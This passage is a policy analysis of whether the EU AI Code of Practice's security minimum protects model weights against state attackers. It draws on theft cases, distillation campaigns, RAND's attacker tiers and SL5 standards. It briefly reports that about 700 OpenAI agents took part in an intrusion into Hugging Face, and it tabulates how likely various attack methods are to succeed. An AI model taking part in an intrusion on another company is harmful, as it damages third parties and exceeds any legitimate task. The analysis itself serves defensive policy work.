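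A federal court issued a temporary restraining order against Li on 2 September 2025. At the hearing that day, his lawyer worried that parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of xAI's "entire code base". An AI company's code is much smaller than its weights and may not include them, so the accusation does not establish that anyone took the weights of Grok, xAI's chatbot model.

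xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for good because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or knew that he might have done so. She called it routine to ask job candidates about their past work. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that Li denies wrongdoing and that, according to OpenAI, he never worked there. xAI's separate case against him was still open at that point.

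Detection software installed under the Code's general rule might have caught the upload, but the Code's measures for protecting weights do not cover xAI's code base.

### Intrusions and accidents

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government and had taken no information about customers or partners. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

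In messages like these, employees may mention which servers hold a model, who can approve access and which defences are not working yet. A thief can use these details to write a convincing request to another employee or to choose whom to bribe.

Suppliers have lost data as well. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken the names and email addresses of some of its business users from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on its website. The attacker got no weights, but could have used the addresses for phishing. KQED reported in July 2026 that Hugging Face, which stores private models for customers, did not know whether the intrusion by OpenAI's agents had exposed customer or partner data.

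Code and models can be exposed without a theft. Anthropic accidentally exposed more than 500,000 lines of source code in 2026, according to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. Around the same time, unreleased models briefly appeared in the menu of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and some customers tried one of them. They could send it requests but could not copy its files. The objective in Appendix 4 closest to the Codex incident covers unauthorised access to the interfaces through which people use a model.

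### What is known about states

In November 2023 Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into Microsoft, in the best-documented case of a state hacking a company that hosts leading models. Its hackers guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication, then used the account to read the email of senior managers and other staff. Microsoft noticed about seven weeks later. In March 2024 it disclosed that the hackers had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems.

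Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud host at the time. But Microsoft found that the hackers were initially looking for what it knew about them, and it has not reported any attempt to take model weights. The case is good evidence that a state can get into such a company, though it provides little evidence that the state wanted AI models.

An attempted attack on OpenAI comes closer to showing that attackers are interested in AI. In October 2024, the company disclosed that a suspected China-based group had emailed malware to its employees while posing as ChatGPT users who needed help. Email filtering, which Appendix 4 also lists, stopped the messages before they reached employees' work inboxes. OpenAI did not establish what the group would have taken.

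After the Ding verdict, a senior FBI official said that Ding had stolen Google's technology "on behalf of China's government". Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and held that the evidence, including the application, did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government.

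The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. One of the four, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, had invested in Zhisuan, and the other three are linked to MiraclePlus. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI has "nothing to do with the so-called ‘stealing of trade secrets’". The sanctions show what the US government believes about these companies, but imposing them requires less proof than a criminal conviction.

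People inside AI companies have also warned about theft. After the 2023 intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, told the board that the company was doing too little to keep China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was sure that people were trying to steal AI companies' technical secrets and said they might be succeeding, but he gave no example. Insiders know the defences well, and governments may hold classified evidence, but outsiders cannot check the insiders' claims or any such evidence.

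Public evidence indicates that states can break into companies that hold valuable weights, and that at least one group with suspected links to China has tried to get into a leading developer. There is no comparable public evidence that a state has taken a leading model's weights.

### Copying through outputs

The largest documented losses of 2026 involved distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million answers from Claude through over 24,000 fake accounts. That averages fewer than 700 answers per account, about what a busy customer might receive in a few months, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways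 around its access restrictions.

In an April memo, the White House accused foreign organisations, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (PC Gamer, citing the Financial Times). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments (TechRadar).

The joint advisory that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published on 8 September names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the advisory also lists which models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests. The targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation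 Attacks* (2026).

The agencies have stronger evidence of the copying than of the Chinese state's part in it. Developers can count accounts and requests, and sometimes trace them to a company. In the advisory, the agencies treat distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy, but CyberScoop reports that they infer this from the scale of the campaigns. Several companies competing to catch up could run campaigns on the same scale without government instructions.

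Better protection of weights would not have prevented any of this, because distillation doesn't require access to the stored files. A developer can instead verify customers' identities, look for accounts that act together, and withhold details that are especially useful for training, such as a model's full written reasoning. Appendix 4 has no objective about distillation. The Code does include monitoring of inputs and outputs, but as a safety measure to prevent dangerous use of the model.

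Distillers also need continued access to the service, unlike thieves who have a copy of the weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as developers get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The campaigns suggest that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax did not have usable copies of the Claude models they were querying. A company that had the weights, and enough chips to run them, could generate as many answers as it liked without opening thousands of fake accounts. The campaigns provide little evidence about whether intelligence services have stolen weights, because they could keep them secret from these companies.

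### Thefts that may be missing from the record

The public record overrepresents leaks and thefts by departing employees. Leakers reveal the loss themselves when they post weights online, and departing employees leave logs that their employers can use in court. An intelligence service has strong reasons to copy and use the weights in secret, and nothing appears to be missing because the developer still has its own copy.

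A loss can easily stay hidden even at a company with extensive monitoring, as it did at Google. Ding had stopped his first series of uploads seven months before Google noticed the later batch. A professional spy would probably not have taken more files or appeared before investors, and without those mistakes Google might never have searched Ding's history.

A company that discovers a theft may also keep it secret to protect an investigation, its share price or its relations with customers. Signatories of the Code must now report stolen weights to the AI Office within five days, but the Code does not require them to tell the public.

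The lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that states have not stolen model weights. Suppose a victim has a 20% chance of detecting a theft by a state, and half of detected thefts become public. Each theft then has a 10% chance of becoming public. If states had carried out five thefts, and these chances were independent, there would be a 59% chance that none had become public.

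## Is the Code's minimum enough against a state?

The Code's fixed minimum requires protection against insiders and about ten professionals with EUR 1 million, but not against states. A company that does not expect a state to attack can therefore comply using defences not designed to stop one.

Those defences would probably not stop a capable state from stealing a leading model's weights. It is harder to say whether the Code should have required more, because no developer could have met the highest standard when the Code was published.

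### The sums involved

Developers rarely publish what their models cost to train. In 2024 RAND cited $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023. For newer models, the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations gives a rough lower bound. Reaching it takes one chip about 7 million hours, which costs about $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

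| Item | Cost | Multiple of the Code's attack budget |
|---|---|---|
| The Code's outside attacker | Up to $1.2 million | 1 |
| Standard state operation (RAND's OC4) | Up to $10 million | 9 |
| Computation for a model at the threshold | $14 million | 12 |
| Training GPT-4 | $78 million | 67 |
| Training Gemini Ultra | Nearly $200 million | 170 |
| Top-priority state operation (OC5) | Up to $1 billion | 850 |

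If a standard state operation had a one-in-five chance of stealing the weights, a state would need five attempts on average, at a total cost of $50 million, a quarter of what Gemini Ultra cost. The real cost is probably lower because, as RAND points out, states reuse hacking tools and infrastructure they already maintain, so one more operation adds little expense. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year.

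These sums show that a state has good reason to try to steal the weights, but Commitment 6 concerns systemic risk, and an expensive model is not necessarily dangerous. The case for a higher minimum also depends on whether the state would succeed and what it would do with the model.

### What a state can do that a gang cannot

A state has advantages beyond its budget. The table gives RAND's estimates of how often one operation would get closer to the model weights of a company with basic security.

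| Method | Ten professionals (OC3) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Finding a less secure copy | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting past a building's access controls | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Getting into a network with no outside connections | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

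Ten professionals are about as good at bribery as a standard state operation. They do worse when an attack requires people trained to get into a building or access to communications networks. A state can also give its agents legal cover.

A signatory that meets the Code's minimum is better defended than the company in these estimates, so an attacker is less likely to succeed against it. But RAND reserves many defences against state methods for SL4 and SL5, which are above the Code's minimum.

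The estimates could also be too low. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. In some cases, states used a new method years or decades before anyone else discovered it.

### The harm from a theft by a state

A developer loses control of stolen weights whether a state or a well-equipped gang has them. A higher minimum is justified only if theft by a state would add to the harm that the state, or someone it shares the model with, could already do. Anthropic once left some state attackers out of its plans because it doubted that theft by them would add to this harm.

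The doubt is reasonable for biological weapons, because a state with a weapons programme has its own experts and gains less from a model's advice than a small group of amateurs would. The doubt is less convincing for AI research. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft SL5 standard, expect the value of leading models to come increasingly from research the models do inside the company. A state that stole such a model could use it to build stronger ones without the original developer's safety measures.

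A state can also lose the weights it steals. In 2017 an unidentified group published hacking tools it had taken from the NSA. Within weeks, the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread, and according to RAND it infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. If an intelligence service failed to protect stolen weights, criminals could get a model they could never have stolen from the developer.

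The Code does not cover some of the harm that worries American authors. Nevo, for example, wants to protect AI as a strategic asset of the United States. A theft that only helped one country's industry catch up with another's would be a commercial and political loss, but not a systemic risk under the AI Act. The Code's case for stopping states has to rest on the risks it covers, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The theft of a model that can automate hacking or AI research would increase at least one of these risks.

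### How AI changes the price of an attack

The Code's team of ten professional attackers can do more now than in 2024, when RAND defined that category of attacker. According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI lowers the expertise, time and resources that sophisticated attacks require. The Commission cites research by the UK AI Security Institute, which tested how long a hacking task the most advanced models can complete without human help. That length has been doubling within months, and recent results suggest that the pace may be increasing.

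Over six months, the ten professionals provide five person-years of labour. A standard state operation uses 100 people for a year, or 100 person-years. AI would have to make the professionals 20 times as productive to close that gap. If their productivity doubled every six months, closing it would take a little over two years. Nobody knows the real rate, because controlled tests of models do not measure how much faster a team of professionals works against a defended company.

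About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, seven times the number of people in RAND's standard state operation. Numbers alone do not make the agents as capable as those people, and criminals normally cannot get a leading model with so many of its safeguards switched off. But the European Commission expects such capabilities to become more accessible to criminals as open-weight models improve.

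Defenders have AI too, but they are often slower to benefit from it. The Commission finds that AI's ability to discover software flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which favours attackers. Nevo adds that defenders usually have to evaluate and approve a new tool before deploying it, while an attacker can use it at once. Leading AI developers are better placed than most companies because they can use a new model to search their own code for flaws before anyone outside has access to the model.

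AI narrows the gap between gangs and states mainly in hacking. It does not give a gang legal cover, wiretaps or agents who can enter a building. The Code's minimum may rise as attackers' tools improve, but the measures in Appendix 4 stay as they were in July 2025, so a company that relies on the list will fall further short of the minimum each year.

### The case for a modest minimum

In the Code's defence, a signatory must already include states in its Security Goal if it expects them to attack. Developers of leading models would struggle to deny that they expect this. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions. Neither officer necessarily endorses the whole draft, but both know why Thiergart and colleagues expect states to attack. The Foundation for American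 Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also counts capable states among the likely attackers of data centres that train leading models.

Even when a company lists states as a threat, the Code does not specify how strong a state operation it must withstand. RAND describes two grades of state operation, whose budgets differ by a factor of 100. A company could plan only for the cheaper kind and claim to have addressed the threat from states.

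A much higher minimum might also have been impossible to meet. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) agree in *AI Security Priorities* that AI companies face state threats that no company can deal with alone. If the Code had required SL5 for every leading model, developers could have complied only by stopping work, and most would probably have refused to sign.

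That argument does not rule out SL4, which the third draft of the Code required for companies that could reasonably foresee state attackers. It also does not make the risk acceptable, and Measure 4.2 makes no exception for protection that is hard to build.

Strong security also slows research. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Under the SL5 draft, staff must test and sign all code before it runs near the weights, and large transfers between data centres must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer rule could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

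Companies would find that loss easier to accept if their competitors bore it too. Nevo argues that a company investing heavily in security on its own puts itself at a disadvantage, which is a reason to have a common rule. The Code can provide one only for its signatories, because Article 55 binds other providers too but does not specify which attackers they must defend against.

Outside testers would also face restrictions. Under the SL5 draft, only people with the highest internal clearance may enter the protected areas unescorted. A tester who needs only the model's answers could work through an interface, but one who studies its internal workings would need access to the most protected systems. Vetting that person could take longer than the time available before launch. Developers could also use security as an excuse to keep critics out, so any stricter rule should require developers to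 vet suitable testers in time.

Another defence of the minimum is that the EU has limited authority over national security. The Treaty on European Union leaves it to each member state, and the AI Act does not change that. The Commission therefore cannot order a national intelligence service to help a developer, but the EU can still regulate a company's own defences. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for critical sectors such as energy and banking, already requires companies to manage risks to their networks, and it does not exempt attacks by states.

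The Code's minimum is worth having, since few attackers are states and it deals with most of the others. Suppose a developer faces 20 attacks a year from criminal groups and one from a state. With weak security, each criminal attack has a 20% chance of success, and at least one is almost certain to succeed. If the minimum cuts that chance to 1% per attack, the yearly risk from criminals falls to 18%. But if the state's attack still has a 50% chance, most of the remaining risk comes from the state, and the minimum has not reduced it.

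The Code's minimum also makes stealing weights a little harder for states. An attacker who uses an unknown software flaw risks revealing it, and RAND notes that the flaw might have been useful in other operations. If ordinary methods fail, a state has to decide whether the weights are worth that risk.

### The time and cost of stronger protection

Estimates of what it takes to stop the strongest states have become more optimistic since 2024. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), companies can already use proven technology to build SL5 data centres for running trained models.

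| Source | What the estimate covers | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Critical measures against the most capable attackers | Perhaps five years |
| Nevo, 2025 | Full-scale SL5 data centres, owned by the US government | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Giving leading developers the option of SL5 | By 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch |
| RAND, August 2026 | SL5 data centres that only run trained models | Possible today |

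RAND's 2026 design divides a data centre into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. It also calls for mathematical proof that the most critical components behave as specified. The data centre would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

A public chatbot could hardly work under those conditions, because it needs constant connections to its users. In 2024 RAND thought that standard products and methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The design also does not protect the weights during training. They first exist in the training cluster, where researchers often need to change the software, and a thief could copy them before the developer moves them somewhere safer.

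Chips are another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate the memory that holds the weights, and that commercial chip makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to request them long before they need them. Thiergart and colleagues also do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough, or whether encryption can secure long-distance links between data centres against a state.

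Nevo's figure of tens of billions appears to cover whole data centres, including chips and power supplies that a developer would need anyway. If security made up a tenth of a $30 billion project, it would cost $3 billion. That is several times the EUR 600 million fine in the earlier example, so the threat of a fine alone would not justify the expense. There appears to be no public estimate of SL4's cost.

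The main project to make SL5 practical is the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, its co-leader described a group of about 40 people who wanted to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026 the task force's technical team had grown to about 100. Participants include government specialists, chip makers and AI companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

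The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo supports the same approach, because having the tools ready does not slow developers down until they use them. But a later switch would not protect weights that a state has already copied. A developer would therefore have to rely on a forecast and decide to switch at least six months before its model becomes dangerous, even though its competitors may not be accepting the same slowdown.

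The lower levels are getting attention too. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists talks on the SL5 requirements, a RAND standard for SL3 and a security framework for AI data centres from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A formal SL3 standard would give the AI Office something firmer to check against than RAND's 2024 benchmarks.

### What other rules require

None of the comparable rules in the United States or the EU requires developers to withstand a state.

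| Measure | Status | What it requires for weights | Protection against states |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Protection that meets a fixed minimum | Only against states the signatory expects |
| California's SB 53 | Law | A published description of the developer's own practices | No set level |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | No set level |
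| US executive order on leading models | Voluntary for developers | Mainly concerns testing and early access | No set level |
| EU action plan of July 2026 | Policy | No new duty | None |

SB 53, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for their most advanced models. The framework must cover how a developer secures unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties" (Mayer Brown, 2025). An intelligence service is an external party, but a developer can comply by describing fairly modest defences. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) accordingly treats the framework as a disclosure requirement. SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the Code does, but it has no equivalent of the Code's ten-professional minimum.

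An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to naming states. It called for security appropriate to the risk from "advanced persistent threats", a term that usually refers to state hackers and similarly patient groups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature then passed a version of the RAISE Act that mentioned "sophisticated actors", but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

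A US federal executive order sets up classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, the order asks participating developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to trusted partners. The NSA's director sets the standards and decides which models meet them, and the group criticises the lack of an outside check on the result. Such tests could identify the models that most need protection, but they do not measure whether a company can protect them.

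NIST has also drafted guidance on AI data centres, SP 800-239. It advises operators to use several layers of security, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary. That advice goes beyond Appendix 4, but NIST guidance does not normally bind private companies.

The EU's July 2026 action plan creates no new obligations, according to Revera's *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan*. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access to American models. The Commission seems more worried about foreign companies or governments cutting Europe off from leading models than about a state stealing one. It plans to support a European capacity to evaluate AI models in 2027, but those evaluations will cover what models can do and how well developers reduce the risks. They could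 include weight protection only if the Commission interprets that task broadly.

The Code is therefore the strictest of the five measures on this one point, but a company can comply with it without a credible defence against a state.

### Raising the minimum

The quickest remedy would be guidance from the AI Office on what "expected" means, because this would not require rewriting the Code. The AI Office could state that developers of the most capable models must expect at least standard state operations (RAND's OC4). Those developers would then have to include such operations in their Security Goal and explain how they plan to stop them.

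The AI Act allows the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a revision of the Code, which could set a higher minimum for models above a certain level of capability. For example, the Code could require protection against OC4 before a model can automate most AI research. The Code would have to define that capability itself, because signatories currently write their own risk tiers and could set the threshold too high.

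The new minimum could also rise in stages. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes a standard that starts with current best practice and later adds protection against sophisticated state attackers. Governments could then require it when they buy AI services. If European public bodies did the same, they would reward companies for better security without having to wait for a new Code.

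In 2024 RAND listed eight urgent measures and thought that companies could complete most of them within about a year if they prioritised them. Appendix 4 does not clearly require two of these: multiple layers of defence, and outside red-teaming that realistically imitates the expected attackers. Adding both would close some of the easier routes for attackers but would not stop a top-priority state operation.

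Governments can provide some protection that companies cannot buy. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society which steps would do most for AI security. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, and sharing threat information and incident reports second. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that several recommendations could benefit the company. This conflict of interest matters less for the top two recommendations, which depend largely on governments.

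Deterrence works only if the victim notices the theft and can identify the thief. If a state gains $1 billion from the weights and has a 20% chance of being caught, the punishment has to cost it more than $5 billion to deter it. Sanctions on a few companies would rarely cost a large country that much. Better detection would help as much as harsher punishment, since doubling the chance of being caught halves the punishment needed.

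Intelligence sharing is more promising in the short term. A government may know that a foreign intelligence service has compromised one of a developer's suppliers, and a warning could let the developer disconnect that supplier before the attackers reach the weights. In its action plan, the European Commission asks ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to explore ways of sharing more threat intelligence with AI providers. ENISA does not conduct espionage, so the most useful warnings would have to come from member states or the United States.

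Nevo also wants the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using methods that private testers cannot copy. This would be the most realistic test of whether a company can withstand a state, but it would also teach the testers how to steal the weights. An American developer might accept that risk with its own government but not with a European one, and Mistral might prefer a European government to the American one. The AI Office could accept a summary of an exercise run by the developer's own government, provided it included how far the attackers got and which weaknesses remained.

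Such work needs staff. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. That would pay for 280 people at $300,000 each, including equipment and offices. The AI Office unit that evaluates models has 36 people.

The EU's best first step is to issue guidance on what "expected" means, because this would take little effort and would make every leading developer that has signed the Code explain how it plans to defend against states. A requirement to reach SL4 would take longer. It would need a starting date that gives companies time to build the security, and interim limits on what they may train or run if they are not ready.
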